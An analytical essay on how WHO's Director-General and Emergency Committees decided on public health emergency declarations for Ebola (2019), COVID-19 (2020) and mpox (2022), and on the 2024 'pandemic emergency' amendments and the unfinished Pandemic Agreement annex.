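On the day of the declaration, Lawrence Gostin wrote for the O'Neill Institute (2019) that the case in Goma had prompted it and that it was long overdue. That seems right. One infected man in a large city with an airport was a vivid warning of what could happen next, but the legal case for a PHEIC had been nearly as strong a month earlier.

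### May a committee weigh the consequences of declaring?

Alexandra Phelan, a specialist in global health law at Georgetown University, set out the main legal objection on the day of the June decision, in a statement published by Newswise (2019). The committee had accepted that the event was extraordinary and had spread internationally, so the remaining question was whether it potentially required a coordinated international response. Phelan thought it clearly did, since the committee was calling for urgent money and support from abroad and asking every country not to restrict travel. She asked what the purpose of a PHEIC was if an outbreak could need all that and still not qualify. In another piece for the O'Neill Institute (2019), Gostin also argued that the outbreak had met the criteria for many months.

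The order of the committee's tasks supports them. WHO's statements from October and April describe the committee's role as advising whether the event is a PHEIC and, if so, what temporary recommendations to make. In June the members reversed these steps, first judging that temporary recommendations would add little and then concluding from this that there was no PHEIC.

The best defence of the committee is that it read "coordinated international response" narrowly, as a response that needs the IHR's own tools. Its wording in July suggests this, since it found that a coordinated response "under the International Health Regulations (2005)" was required. If so, the members could admit in June that Congo needed help and still think a declaration was the wrong way to get it, because WHO, the United Nations and aid organizations were already working together there. But the definition does not contain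 the words "under the International Health Regulations", and it is hard to argue that an outbreak that already has a United Nations emergency coordinator does not potentially require international coordination.

The committee's practical judgment about the recommendations was sounder than its legal reasoning. In June it had issued "public health advice" that covered border screening, vaccination, preparations in neighbouring countries and opposition to travel restrictions. Most of this reappeared in July as formal temporary recommendations, some almost word for word. The July text added a few measures, such as closer work with airlines, and warned more forcefully against closing borders. Phelan argued that formal recommendations would carry more weight, because countries had agreed to comply with them or give WHO scientific reasons for not doing so. This argument somewhat overstates their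 force, since governments must justify significant restrictions under Article 43 even without a PHEIC.

The members also had good reason to fear border closures. Catherine Worsnop, who studies how governments respond to outbreaks, found that close to a quarter of states had imposed trade or travel barriers against WHO's advice during H1N1 in 2009 and Ebola in 2014. She argues that a declaration may make this worse, because WHO cannot penalize governments for ignoring its recommendations. The effect of a declaration is hard to separate from that of the outbreak, since WHO tends to declare when an outbreak is worsening. But even a few closures could have done damage in eastern Congo. Traders and their customers depended on the crossings, and a closed post would have sent travellers along paths where nobody checked them for fever.

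Phelan cited the same danger as a reason to declare a PHEIC. She expected that countries might restrict travel anyway if the virus spread further, and thought a PHEIC would let Tedros formally recommend against it. Jeremy Farrar, then director of the medical research charity Wellcome, respected the committee's decision but believed a PHEIC would have been justified, and he expected it to bring political support, better security and more money. So the critics were weighing consequences too. Farrar and Aavitsland disagreed largely on the factual question of what a declaration would do, and neither had much evidence. WHO had declared only a handful of PHEICs, and each had coincided with a worsening outbreak and heavy press coverage.

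Whether the committee should have considered consequences depends partly on which decision is at issue. Consequences are plainly relevant to the choice of recommendations. The committee's worry about borders also has some basis in Article 12, which mentions interference with international traffic. But the article requires a determination of whether an event *is* a PHEIC, with no separate step for deciding whether declaring one would be wise. On the text, then, the critics had the better argument in June, and probably in April as well.

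Keeping the two questions apart would also make refusals easier to interpret. If a committee may refuse because a declaration would do harm, other governments cannot tell whether a refusal means that the danger is small or that the committee expects a harmful reaction. Steffen and Tedros had to keep explaining that "no PHEIC" did not mean "no emergency". Phelan suggested an intermediate level of alarm for regional emergencies, which might have suited this outbreak, but frightened governments could close their borders in response to that too.

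In 2014 the reasoning had been confined to internal emails, but this time the committee gave its reasons in published statements and at press conferences, so Phelan could compare them with the definition on the same day. The habit of weighing consequences has still persisted. *What leads to a Public Health Emergency of International Concern?* (Craig, Sheel and colleagues, 2026) lists geopolitics and effects on travel and trade among the factors that shape such decisions, including the one on the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the same region.

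### Money and borders after the declaration

Tedros insisted in July that he had not declared the emergency to raise money, although WHO estimated that stopping the epidemic would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Congo's health minister, Oly Ilunga, accepted the decision but hoped that it had not resulted from pressure by groups that wanted to raise funds for humanitarian organizations, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Congo ebola outbreak declared a global health emergency* (2019). The United States Agency for International Development welcomed the declaration and promised to "continue to scale up" its support, wording that suggests it had already planned the increase.

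Three months later, when Tedros extended the PHEIC on 18 October, he deplored the lack of funding, as Medical Xpress' *Ebola still an 'urgent' global health emergency* (2019) reports. This is some evidence for Aavitsland's view that there was little to gain from a declaration. But the declaration may still have raised some money, because donors might have given even less without it, and needs were growing as the epidemic went on.

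The declaration's effect on borders is harder to judge. Under the July recommendations, all countries were to keep their borders open and not restrict travel or trade. Rwanda nevertheless closed its border with Goma for several hours on 1 August, after more cases in the city. Those cases are a more likely cause than the declaration, which was two weeks old. In October the committee still recommended screening at the crossings, according to UN News' *UN Committee says Ebola in DR Congo still an international public health*, and WHO still rated the risk as very high in the region and low worldwide.

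Phelan, who had wanted the declaration, warned in July that some governments might not report their next outbreak if they came to see a PHEIC as a punishment. Congo had reported this outbreak promptly, and its health minister had spent the following year resisting a declaration. Tedros ended the PHEIC on 26 June 2020, according to WHO's *Ebola Virus Disease in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*.

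## COVID-19 in 2020 and mpox in 2022: what happened when committees split

The Emergency Committee on Ebola in Congo gave Tedros a clear answer at each meeting, and he followed it. In January 2020, a committee on the new coronavirus in China split about evenly, and he waited another week before declaring a PHEIC. In July 2022, a committee on mpox split nine to six against a declaration, and he declared a PHEIC two days later. Tedros delayed a declaration after the first split but not after the second, and the IHR contain no rule for interpreting a divided committee.

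### How the Wuhan cluster reached WHO

On 30 December 2019 the Wuhan Municipal Health Commission, the city's health authority, sent hospitals two urgent notices about cases of unexplained pneumonia linked to a seafood market. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021) identifies three routes by which the news reached WHO the next day:

- Taiwan's Centers for Disease Control saw media references to the outbreak and emailed WHO through the IHR reporting system to ask for more information.
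- ProMED, an online disease-alert service, posted a machine translation of a Chinese business site's report on one of the notices, and WHO's system for scanning open sources picked it up.
- The Wuhan commission published a bulletin about 27 cases that afternoon. WHO's office in China noticed it and told the regional office.

None of these was a notification from the Chinese government, but WHO's first public account obscured this. In its April timeline, WHO (2020) wrote that the Wuhan commission had "reported a cluster of cases" but did not say whom it had told. At the end of June, WHO (2020) replaced this with a version stating that its country office had found the commission's statement on a website. Medical Xpress (2020) reported that the correction drew attention because US President Donald Trump was accusing WHO of complacency towards Beijing.

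It is harder to decide whether China broke its duty to notify. Laboratories had found signs of a new coronavirus resembling the one that causes SARS, but the list of always-notifiable diseases covers only SARS itself. Officials therefore had to use the four-question test, and the cluster should have passed it easily. The cause was unknown, and patients were not responding to the usual pneumonia treatments. A substantial minority had no known link to the market, so the disease might have been spreading between people.

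It is less clear whether China met the deadlines, because the 24 hours for notification run from the end of the assessment, and outsiders cannot easily establish when that was. Counted from the notices of 30 December, the 48 hours for assessment and 24 hours for notification ran out on 2 January. Chinese officials first briefed WHO's country office, on 44 cases, on 3 January, which looks like a day's delay.

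The rule that a state must reply to a WHO verification request within 24 hours has a similar problem. WHO's regional office asked China for information on 1 January, and WHO's representative in Beijing repeated the request the next day. If either request started the 24 hours, China was probably late. But the panel dates the formal request under Article 10 to 3 January, the day China replied.

A day or two mattered less than what China shared afterwards. The Wuhan Institute of Virology had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus by 2 January, but other countries could not see a sequence until 11 January. The IHR require countries to keep sending WHO laboratory results but set no deadline in hours. In its companion report, *How an outbreak became a pandemic* (2021), the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response judged that some of the IHR's requirements on sharing information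 were too vague, and that details about the cases had not become available quickly enough.

Detection worked much better under the revised rules than it had during SARS. WHO heard of the cluster within about a day of the local alert, without waiting for a government to report it, and on 5 January it told all member states through its IHR information system.

### What WHO told other countries

For the next two weeks WHO was cautious about whether people were infecting one another. On 14 January it told reporters that limited transmission between people was "certainly possible". The same day it wrote on Twitter that preliminary Chinese investigations had found no clear evidence of such transmission. On 19 January its regional office announced that there was some evidence, and a day later Chinese experts confirmed the transmission on national television, adding that health workers were among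 the infected.

The panel thought WHO should have reversed the burden of proof. It argued that, given what doctors know about respiratory infections, WHO could have advised countries to assume that the virus spread between people unless evidence showed otherwise. This would have been good advice in January 2020. As a general rule it would cause some false alarms, because a new animal virus can cause severe pneumonia in people without spreading well among them, as H5N1 influenza had done for years. But assuming transmission for a few weeks does little harm if the advice is to isolate patients and protect hospital staff, and much more harm if governments respond by stopping flights.

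### The meeting of 22–23 January 2020

On 22 January, Tedros convened a committee of 15 experts, chaired by Didier Houssin. After the first session he announced that the members were split and needed another day. According to Healio's *WHO delays decision on declaring an emergency over Wuhan coronavirus* (2020), he said WHO needed more information before proceeding. That day China announced new measures to contain the virus in Wuhan, and Tedros asked the committee to study them when it met again.

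On 23 January Chinese officials told the committee that they had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. A quarter of confirmed cases were severe, according to the committee's statement (WHO, 2020). A preliminary estimate suggested that each patient infected 1.4 to 2.5 others on average. The virus had already passed through four generations of cases in Wuhan, and Thailand, Japan and South Korea had each found infected travellers. Wuhan had closed its public transport.

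The members were still split. WHO describes them as "equally divided", which can only be roughly true of a committee of 15 unless someone was absent or undecided. Several thought it too early for a PHEIC because of its "restrictive and binary nature", which meant choosing between the highest alarm and none. They asked WHO to consider an intermediate level. (When governments amended the Regulations in 2024, they added a level above the PHEIC instead.) The committee did not advise a declaration, and Tedros accepted that.

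The panel concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by the committee's first meeting. It stated this right after describing the Annex 2 notification test, without working through the separate definition of a PHEIC there. The outbreak also fit that definition. It was extraordinary because a new virus was passing between people and had led China to shut down transport in a major city. It had already crossed borders, and countries clearly might need to act together.

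The members who wanted to wait were right that important facts were missing, including the source of the virus and how easily it spread. But the definition requires a risk of international spread, and nobody doubted there was one. Their objection to the binary choice was a complaint about the design of the declaration system. Some members seem to have asked whether a declaration would help as well as whether the event met the definition, as in the Ebola meeting of June 2019.

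The committee was split about evenly, so Tedros could have declared an emergency without overruling a majority. The panel later read the law as supporting a declaration at that point. Tedros instead treated the lack of agreement as a reason to wait.

### The declaration and the lost month

Tedros flew to Beijing, met President Xi Jinping on 28 January, and reconvened the committee two days later. By then China had 7,711 confirmed cases, nearly 14 times as many as a week earlier, and 12,167 suspected cases. The committee's statement (WHO, 2020) lists 83 cases in 18 other countries, three of which had seen transmission between people. WHO's later timeline gives 98 cases and four countries with such transmission. This time the committee advised that the outbreak was a PHEIC, and Tedros declared one the same day, 30 January.

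The panel had already criticized this timing in its interim report of January 2021. That report also found that Chinese officials could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020, according to Nebehay's *Independent pandemic review panel critical of China and WHO delays*. The panel's final report again called the time between the first reports of the cluster and the declaration too long, according to UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures*. Only about a week of that time fell between the two committee meetings. The rest was spent recognizing the disease, sharing information about it and convening the committee for the first time.

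The week's delay probably did not change the course of the pandemic, given the panel's account of what governments did next. On 30 January the committee thought it "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries found and isolated patients early, traced their contacts and encouraged people to keep their distance. Most governments did not adopt such measures until March, and the panel called February 2020 "a lost month". Governments might not have acted any sooner if the declaration had come on 23 January.

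On 4 February Tedros told WHO's Executive Board that there was a window of opportunity, since countries outside China had only 176 cases. By the end of the month 53 countries had confirmed cases. Officials underestimated how far the virus had spread, partly because they mostly tested people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan, and so missed people who had no symptoms or had been infected locally.

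The panel gave two reasons for the inaction. Many governments did not understand the threat or know how to respond to it, and waiting seemed cheaper than acting while the consequences of the virus were uncertain. A PHEIC could do little about the second reason because it brings no money and does not oblige governments to trace contacts.

Several governments acted before the declaration. Taiwan and Hong Kong had announced by 1 January that they would screen incoming travellers. Thailand activated its emergency operations centre by 4 January, nine days before it confirmed its first case. Vietnam's deputy prime minister ordered an urgent action plan on 16 January, and Singapore set up a task force of several ministries on 22 January. Most governments that acted early had experience of SARS or MERS, and they responded to press reports and WHO's first alerts.

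The panel compared 28 countries and found that those that acted early and comprehensively did much better than those that waited. The comparison cannot show how many deaths early action prevented, because the panel chose the countries to represent the best, worst and median death rates, and the early movers also tended to have recent experience of outbreaks and clear lines of authority. But it does show that the countries with good results had not needed a PHEIC to recognize that the cluster was dangerous.

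### The word "pandemic"

On 11 March 2020 Tedros said that COVID-19 could be "characterized as a pandemic". By then WHO had reports of 118,000 cases in 114 countries. The IHR did not then use or define the word, so the announcement gave WHO no new powers and states no new duties. The PHEIC, the strongest alarm the Regulations then provided, had been in force for almost six weeks.

According to the panel, calls for WHO to use the word "pandemic" had grown during February because many people did not understand that a PHEIC was already WHO's highest level of alarm. Tedros eventually used it because he was alarmed by both the spread of the disease and the lack of action. The word may have reached people whom the technical term had not. A priest in São Paulo told the panel that once WHO declared a pandemic, people there understood what it was and that it was coming to them.

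Many governments took serious measures around the time Tedros called COVID-19 a pandemic on 11 March 2020. Italy introduced strict rules the day before he spoke, Spain and France did so shortly after Italy, and the United States declared a national emergency on 13 March. Hospitals in several countries were filling up, and the panel attributed the measures mainly to rising cases at home. The word "pandemic" may have made it easier for some leaders to justify restrictions, but its effect cannot be separated from that of the epidemic itself.

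The panel called the IHR a "conservative instrument" that constrained rapid action. It argued that information about outbreaks now travels almost instantly, while the Regulations require confidentiality, verification and a threshold for declaring an emergency, and emphasize what countries should not do more than what they should. This criticism fits January, when verification and the committee's hesitation slowed the alarm, better than February, when no rule in the IHR prevented a government from buying masks or testing more people. Tedros ended the COVID-19 emergency in May 2023.

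### Mpox: eleven to three, then nine to six

The mpox virus, which WHO still called monkeypox in 2022, is related to the smallpox virus. Doctors first identified a human case in 1970, and for decades the virus caused small outbreaks in West and Central Africa, mostly after contact with infected animals or within households. In 2022 it spread in dozens of countries with no earlier cases. Most patients outside Africa were men who had sex with men, many of them with several partners. The illness usually passed without treatment, though some patients had severe pain.

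Tedros first convened a committee on mpox on 23 June 2022, when WHO knew of 3,040 cases in 47 countries. The committee advised against declaring a PHEIC, and he agreed, according to WHO's *Final report by the first IHR (2005) Emergency Committee* (2022). Down To Earth's *Emergency Committee meeting indication enough of how serious the monkeypox outbreak is* (2022) quotes him saying that the members' consensus report reflected "differing views". He later revealed that eleven members had opposed a declaration and three had favoured one.

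The committee met again on 21 July, with 15 of its 16 members taking part. Countries had now reported 14,533 cases and five deaths, three in Nigeria and two in the Central African Republic. In June the members had drawn up nine considerations for reassessing the outbreak. According to the July report, which WHO (2022) published with the declaration, only two of these had changed significantly: more countries had reported a first case, and cases had increased in some countries in West and Central Africa. WHO still rated the risk as moderate worldwide and high in Europe.

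This time the members could not agree on any advice. The report lists the arguments on each side without saying how many members supported each. Those in favour of a declaration argued that the outbreak met all three parts of the definition. They pointed out that cases were rising in a growing number of countries, that how the virus was spreading was not fully understood, and that children and pregnant women had also been infected. They also argued that the disease might become permanently established, because immunity to this family of viruses had fallen since smallpox was eradicated. Some saw a moral duty to use every available tool, because the disease was affecting the same community that AIDS had struck first.

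They also hoped that a PHEIC would bring money and political attention and help countries share limited vaccine supplies fairly. WHO officials said at the time that a manufacturer had 16.4 million doses of the main vaccine in bulk but had put only about a million into vials. Roughly half of the countries with cases had secured access to the vaccine.

Opponents replied that WHO's risk assessment had not changed since June, that few people became severely ill, and that most cases were in 12 countries in Europe and the Americas. Cases showed early signs of decline in some places, although Spain's falling numbers were probably incomplete because of reporting delays. Opponents also thought that measures aimed at the most affected group could still stop the outbreak. Modellers partly supported this view, estimating that each patient infected more than one other person on average among men who had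 sex with men, but fewer than one in other settings.

The opponents' other main argument was that a declaration could do harm. It might increase stigma against gay and bisexual men, especially in countries where homosexuality is a crime, and frighten people at low risk into seeking scarce vaccine. They also doubted that it would help African countries that needed laboratories and trained staff. Supporters acknowledged the danger of stigma but thought WHO should address it directly.

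The stigma argument was serious, since a man who fears exposure or arrest may avoid a clinic and keep infecting others. But it concerns the consequences of a declaration, not whether the outbreak met the definition. The arguments about mild illness and limited spread were more relevant to the definition, because they could mean that the event was not extraordinary. Still, the report's list of opposing arguments contains no direct claim that the outbreak failed any of the three criteria.

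### A declaration without the committee's support

Tedros declared a PHEIC on 23 July. At the press conference (transcript in WHO, 2022), he went through the five factors that Article 12 requires him to consider. He said that the virus had spread rapidly to many countries that had not seen it before, that the outbreak met the criteria, that the committee had not reached a consensus, and that the scientific evidence was insufficient. He assessed the risk as moderate in most of the world and the risk of interference with traffic as low for the time being.

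Only the first two of these factors clearly favoured a declaration. The Director-General also gave the lack of knowledge about how the mpox virus was spreading as one reason for his decision in 2022. In January 2020, he had asked the committee to keep deliberating on COVID-19 because he lacked information.

| | COVID-19, 22–23 January 2020 | Mpox, 21 July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Members' views | about evenly divided | nine against a PHEIC, six for |
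| Reported cases | 557 in China | 14,533 in 72 countries |
| Reported deaths | 17 | 5 |
| Outcome of the meeting | no advice to declare | no agreed advice |
| Tedros's decision | waited and reconvened the committee a week later | declared a PHEIC two days later |

A reporter for *Science* said that, as far as he knew, no Director-General had declared a PHEIC without a committee's recommendation under the 2005 rules. Mike Ryan, the head of WHO's emergencies programme, confirmed this but denied that Tedros was going against the committee, since it had not reached a consensus. Tedros, who said he had acted as a "tie-breaker", disclosed the committee's nine-to-six split only when another reporter asked for the count.

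The nine-to-six split was close but not a tie. Ryan's description is more defensible if a committee can advise only by consensus, because then there was no advice to overrule. But that would mean Tedros had also received no advice after the split over COVID-19, when he presented himself as accepting the committee's position. The January statement leaves some room to distinguish the two cases, since that committee said its initial advice had been against a PHEIC. It is still hard to see why a more even split justified waiting in 2020 if a less even one allowed a declaration in 2022.

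The simplest argument for Tedros's decision is that, legally, the committee only advises. He told reporters that the members do not formally vote, because a vote would turn their advice into a decision. In his view the outbreak met the definition, and the opponents' strongest arguments were not about whether it did. If he had treated their majority as binding, he would have let nine advisers refuse a declaration partly because they disliked its likely effects. Waiting for consensus would have been worse, because a few members could then block a declaration indefinitely.

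There is also a practical argument for letting the Director-General depart from the committee's preference. Specialists can disagree for good reasons when a disease behaves in new ways, and somebody has to decide before the evidence is complete. After COVID-19, people were well aware of the harm that waiting could do. A Director-General who always followed the committee's preference would contribute only formal approval.

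The argument against the decision is that it weakens a check on the Director-General's power. He already picks the committee and sets its agenda, so if he can also overrule a majority of its members, the committee restrains him only by making disagreement embarrassing. The problem is worse if he can call a nine-to-six split a tie and say the committee left the choice to him. A more timid Director-General could also use the precedent to refuse to declare an emergency when most experts wanted one. A government that feared travel restrictions would have a reason to lobby for that refusal.

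Members may also make less effort to reach a common position if they expect a close split to leave the choice to the Director-General. Because the unchanged risk assessment was one of the opponents' main points, Tedros should have explained more fully why the outbreak was a PHEIC in July but not in June. He cited its growth from 47 countries to 75, but his own staff had not thought that this growth raised the risk.

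On balance, the Director-General's decision was within his powers and easier to reconcile with the definition than a refusal would have been. His explanation was weaker. A Director-General who overrules a majority should say so plainly and give reasons for rejecting its arguments. Publishing the count with the committee's report would also help, so that governments would not depend on a journalist's question to learn that a majority had disagreed with him.

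The mpox vote is also relevant to the proposal, made after the West African Ebola epidemic, to let a standing committee declare emergencies itself. If such a committee had decided by simple majority and split the same way, it would not have declared an mpox emergency in July 2022. With COVID-19, an even split would probably have caused the same delay. Giving the decision to experts would prevent a hesitant Director-General from blocking a declaration, but these two committees were themselves more hesitant than the definition required.

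On 20 October 2022 the mpox committee agreed by consensus that the outbreak still met the criteria for a PHEIC, according to WHO's *Third meeting of the International Health Regulations (2005) (IHR) Emergency Committee* (2022). This gives some support to Tedros's decision to declare the emergency, since the outbreak could only still meet the criteria if it had met them before. But the members were now deciding whether to end an existing emergency, and they had three more months of evidence. Some who had opposed the declaration may have thought that withdrawing it early would do more harm than keeping it. Tedros ended the emergency on 11 May 2023, according to WHO's *Mpox IHR Emergency Committee*.

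A second mpox emergency began on 14 August 2024, when the disease was spreading quickly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and had reached neighbouring countries that had not reported it before. This time the committee advised Tedros that the event was a PHEIC, and he declared one the same day. He ended it on 5 September 2025.

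## The pandemic emergency: a second, higher level of alarm

When COVID-19 appeared, the PHEIC was the only level of alarm in the IHR, which had no term for a pandemic. Several members of the COVID-19 committee wanted a lower level that they could recommend early, while the people urging Tedros to say "pandemic" wanted a higher one. In 2024 governments added a higher level to the Regulations, called a "pandemic emergency", and rejected the lower one.

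### The designs that governments rejected

The idea of a level below the PHEIC predates COVID-19. The Stocking panel proposed one in 2015, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, and in 2019 Phelan suggested one for regional emergencies. When the COVID-19 committee advised a declaration on 30 January 2020, it again asked WHO to explore an intermediate level, preferably one that would not require renegotiating the Regulations. In early 2020, Tedros talked about a traffic-light scale, with a yellow level between green and red.

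The United States put these ideas into legal language in January 2022. Under its proposal, the Director-General could issue an "intermediate public health alert" about an event that fell short of a PHEIC but deserved more attention from other countries. WHO's regional directors could also declare emergencies of regional concern. In later negotiations the lower level reappeared as an "early action alert".

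A middle level of alarm would have suited the Ebola outbreak in eastern Congo, where the committee kept advising against a declaration while appealing for money and staff. It would also have given the committee that was divided on 23 January 2020 an option to agree on.

But a committee that can agree on a yellow alert may stay at that level. Members who doubted that COVID-19 was a PHEIC might have been content with yellow for weeks. Governments that did little after the PHEIC was declared would hardly have done more after a milder alert. Others might have closed their borders at yellow, so countries would have risked losing trade over more of the outbreaks they reported. WHO can also warn countries without a formal alert level, as it did in its early message to member states about the Wuhan cluster.

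Regional emergencies have a different weakness. A region's governments choose its WHO director, who would then have to declare emergencies in their countries. In 2014 even staff at WHO headquarters worried about offending West African governments.

The Independent Panel, which reviewed the response to COVID-19, wanted WHO to base declarations on clear, objective and published criteria. If the criteria were numerical, outsiders could check whether they had been met, and a committee would find it harder to refuse a declaration simply because it disliked the likely consequences. But no one can choose the right threshold for a disease that does not exist yet, and a threshold also gives a government a reason to keep its count below it, perhaps by leaving out untested patients, as Guinea did with Ebola.

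More than 100 states had proposed or endorsed over 300 amendments to the Regulations by the September 2022 deadline, according to *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025). After fifteen months of talks, negotiators kept only a small fraction of them. Habibi and colleagues attribute this to what was politically possible in the time available.

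Governments probably found a level above the PHEIC easier to accept in such talks than one below it. The higher level would apply only to rare catastrophes, so no government had to expect more alarms about its ordinary outbreaks. It also addressed the complaint that WHO had no authority to declare a pandemic. At the same time, governments were negotiating a separate Pandemic Agreement, which needed a legal event to trigger its emergency provisions.

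The early action alert was dropped so quietly that at least one government seems to have missed the change. In July 2025 Algeria's health ministry wrote to WHO to welcome a new early warning mechanism that would come before a PHEIC, but the amendments contain no such mechanism.

### The definition, condition by condition

A pandemic emergency is a kind of PHEIC, so an event must first meet the ordinary definition. A communicable disease must also be its cause, which rules out a chemical leak or a radiation accident, however bad. The amended Article 1, in the marked-up text that the European Commission published, then adds four conditions, all of which the event must meet:

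1. It has spread widely to and within multiple states, or is at high risk of doing so.
2. It is exceeding the capacity of health systems in those states to respond, or is at high risk of doing so.
3. It is causing substantial social or economic disruption, including to international traffic and trade, or is at high risk of doing so.
4. It requires "rapid, equitable and enhanced coordinated international action", involving all parts of government and society.

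The condition on spread has two parts, spread to multiple states and spread within them. If travellers carry a virus to thirty countries, it has spread to those countries, but it has not spread widely within them until local people start infecting one another. "Multiple" could mean three states or fifty.

Whether an outbreak exceeds a health system's capacity depends on the hospitals as much as on the virus. A few hundred patients with severe pneumonia could overwhelm a country with a few dozen intensive care beds, while a rich neighbour could treat the same number with little difficulty. The Regulations do not specify whether health systems must be failing in all the affected states, in most of them or only in some. The condition is fairly easy to meet if a few poor countries are enough, but if most affected countries must be in trouble, the Director-General may have to wait until it is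 too late to prepare.

The next condition is substantial disruption. Governments, rather than the disease itself, cause much of this disruption by closing schools and borders, sometimes without good reason. An overreaction could therefore help turn a PHEIC into a pandemic emergency, and the new label could provoke more closures. No figure, such as a fall in trade or a number of cancelled flights, defines "substantial".

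The first three conditions include the term "high risk", which allows the Director-General to act before the damage is done, but they set no probability for it. Advisers could therefore disagree while using the words in their normal sense. One might think a one-in-ten chance of overwhelmed hospitals on several continents is plainly a high risk because the harm would be so great, while another might want the outcome to be more likely than not.

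The last condition is stricter than its equivalent in the definition of a PHEIC. A pandemic emergency must require a coordinated response, whereas an ordinary PHEIC need only "potentially" require one. The word "equitable" is also strange in a definition, because whether a response has to be fair depends on what governments owe each other and is not a factual question like whether a virus is spreading.

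The definition contains no death rate, so severity counts only indirectly, through crowded hospitals and disrupted lives. It still improves on the influenza phases of 2009, which measured only spread. H1N1, which caused mostly mild illness, would have been a doubtful case under the new definition, and mpox in July 2022 would more clearly have failed to meet it.

### An illustration: COVID-19 on 30 January 2020

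The table illustrates how the definition might work, using the figures that the committee had on the day of the COVID-19 declaration. The level did not exist in 2020, and WHO made no such assessment.

| Condition | What was known on 30 January 2020 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| PHEIC caused by a communicable disease | a new coronavirus, which Tedros declared a PHEIC that day | yes |
| Wide spread to and within multiple states | 7,711 confirmed cases in China; 83 in 18 other countries, three of them with transmission between people | only as a high risk |
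| Health systems beyond their capacity | Wuhan was building emergency hospitals; other countries had few patients | in Wuhan; elsewhere only as a high risk |
| Substantial disruption | Wuhan had shut down its public transport | in China, yes |
| Enhanced international action required | the committee wanted countries to isolate patients and trace contacts | probably |

The conditions on spread and capacity are the difficult ones, and both depend on whether other countries could contain the virus. If they could not, it would spread widely within them and overwhelm their hospitals within weeks. The committee thought that day that countries could still interrupt the spread. On the same evidence, a Director-General who agreed could reasonably have declared only a PHEIC, while one who doubted it could have cited the early estimate that each patient infected more than one other person and declared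 a pandemic emergency.

So the answers to all four conditions depend on a view about containment. Someone who is pessimistic about it will tend to answer "yes" to all four, and an optimist will answer "no" to at least two. The definition directs attention to the right question but, like the definition of a PHEIC, leaves the answer to judgment.

By 11 March, when Tedros used the word "pandemic", few people could have denied that COVID-19 qualified as a pandemic emergency. He could therefore have used the new level at almost any point in the preceding six weeks. An early date seems unlikely, though, because the committee had split over the ordinary PHEIC only a week before recommending it.

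### How the Director-General decides

Under the new paragraph 4 *bis* of Article 12, once the Director-General has determined that an event is a PHEIC, he or she "shall further determine" whether it is also a pandemic emergency. The Director-General considers the same five matters for both decisions, and a split committee would leave the same uncertainty as before.

When declaring a PHEIC under the amended text, the Director-General must also decide whether the event is a pandemic emergency. Tedros made the first such decision in May 2026, for Bundibugyo Ebola. The text sets no timetable for revisiting that decision if the outbreak grows. The rule for ending an emergency refers to "the relevant definition", which suggests that a Director-General could end a pandemic emergency and keep the underlying PHEIC in force.

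### What the label changes under the IHR

The amended IHR attach no extra duties to a pandemic emergency and give the Director-General no powers beyond those already available in a PHEIC. The new provisions on medicines and vaccines apply during any PHEIC, "including a pandemic emergency", and temporary recommendations remain advice at both levels.

The duties at either level fall mostly on WHO. Under Article 13, the Director-General must assess what health products countries need and whether they can get and afford them, and must publish the results. WHO must also use existing systems for distributing supplies, or help set up new ones, and support countries that want to expand production or research. If the manufacturer has agreed, WHO should give a country the technical file on a vaccine or drug within 30 days of a request, so that the country's regulator can approve the product faster.

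As far as their laws and resources allow, states are to disclose, "as appropriate", relevant terms of their own research contracts and encourage companies in their territory to make access fairer.

These provisions address the failure that left poor countries waiting for vaccine in both 2009 and 2021. But WHO, which has the strongest obligations, has the least control over supply. It owns no vaccine factories and cannot suspend a patent. Habibi and colleagues call the duty to remove barriers a possible "poisoned chalice", because WHO could be blamed for shortages it cannot end.

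### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

The pandemic emergency label is meant to have its main practical effect through the WHO Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. The treaty repeats the IHR's definition of a pandemic emergency and relies on the Director-General to decide, under Article 12 of the IHR, whether one exists.

Under the supply terms, participating manufacturers would sign binding contracts with WHO. In a pandemic emergency, each would give WHO rapid access to a target of 20 percent of the relevant vaccines, treatments and tests as it produced them. Each would donate at least 10 percent of its production, and WHO could buy the rest of the 20 percent at affordable prices. *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026), from Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the treaty, points out that governments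 still have to decide which manufacturers count as participating.

They are supposed to settle that in an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return receive some of the products that companies develop from them. Negotiators missed their deadline of the May 2026 Assembly, and Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that they asked for up to another year. No country can sign or ratify the Agreement until the annex is ready.

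Trust is the main obstacle. Developing countries want the users of pathogen data to sign enforceable contracts. Developed countries favour anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Open databases help scientists work quickly, which matters at the start of a pandemic. But if downloads are anonymous, nobody can later ask the companies that downloaded a sequence for vaccine, and the country that found the virus may be among the last to receive it.

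Negotiators are also arguing about which pathogens the annex should cover. Ramakrishnan (2026) reports in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* that the draft before them in September 2026 covered any pathogen that could both sustain transmission between people and cause a pandemic emergency. They still had to discuss how to assess that risk, whether to add a list of pathogens as examples, and whether to leave out influenza viruses. Governments had much the same argument about the IHR's disease list in 2004.

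Under the draft, the definition would matter long before any declaration. A country would have to share a virus because it *might* cause a pandemic emergency, but the 20 percent target would apply only once the Director-General had declared one. A health ministry could therefore hand over samples from an outbreak that is never declared a pandemic emergency, in which case manufacturers would not owe WHO that share of their output.

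The latest round of negotiations ended on 13 November 2026 without a final text. Negotiators reported significant progress and planned three more sessions between January and March, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* gives May 2027 as the new target. Even if negotiators meet that target, the Agreement takes effect only after 60 ratifications. A pandemic emergency declared before then would not oblige any company to supply WHO under the Agreement.

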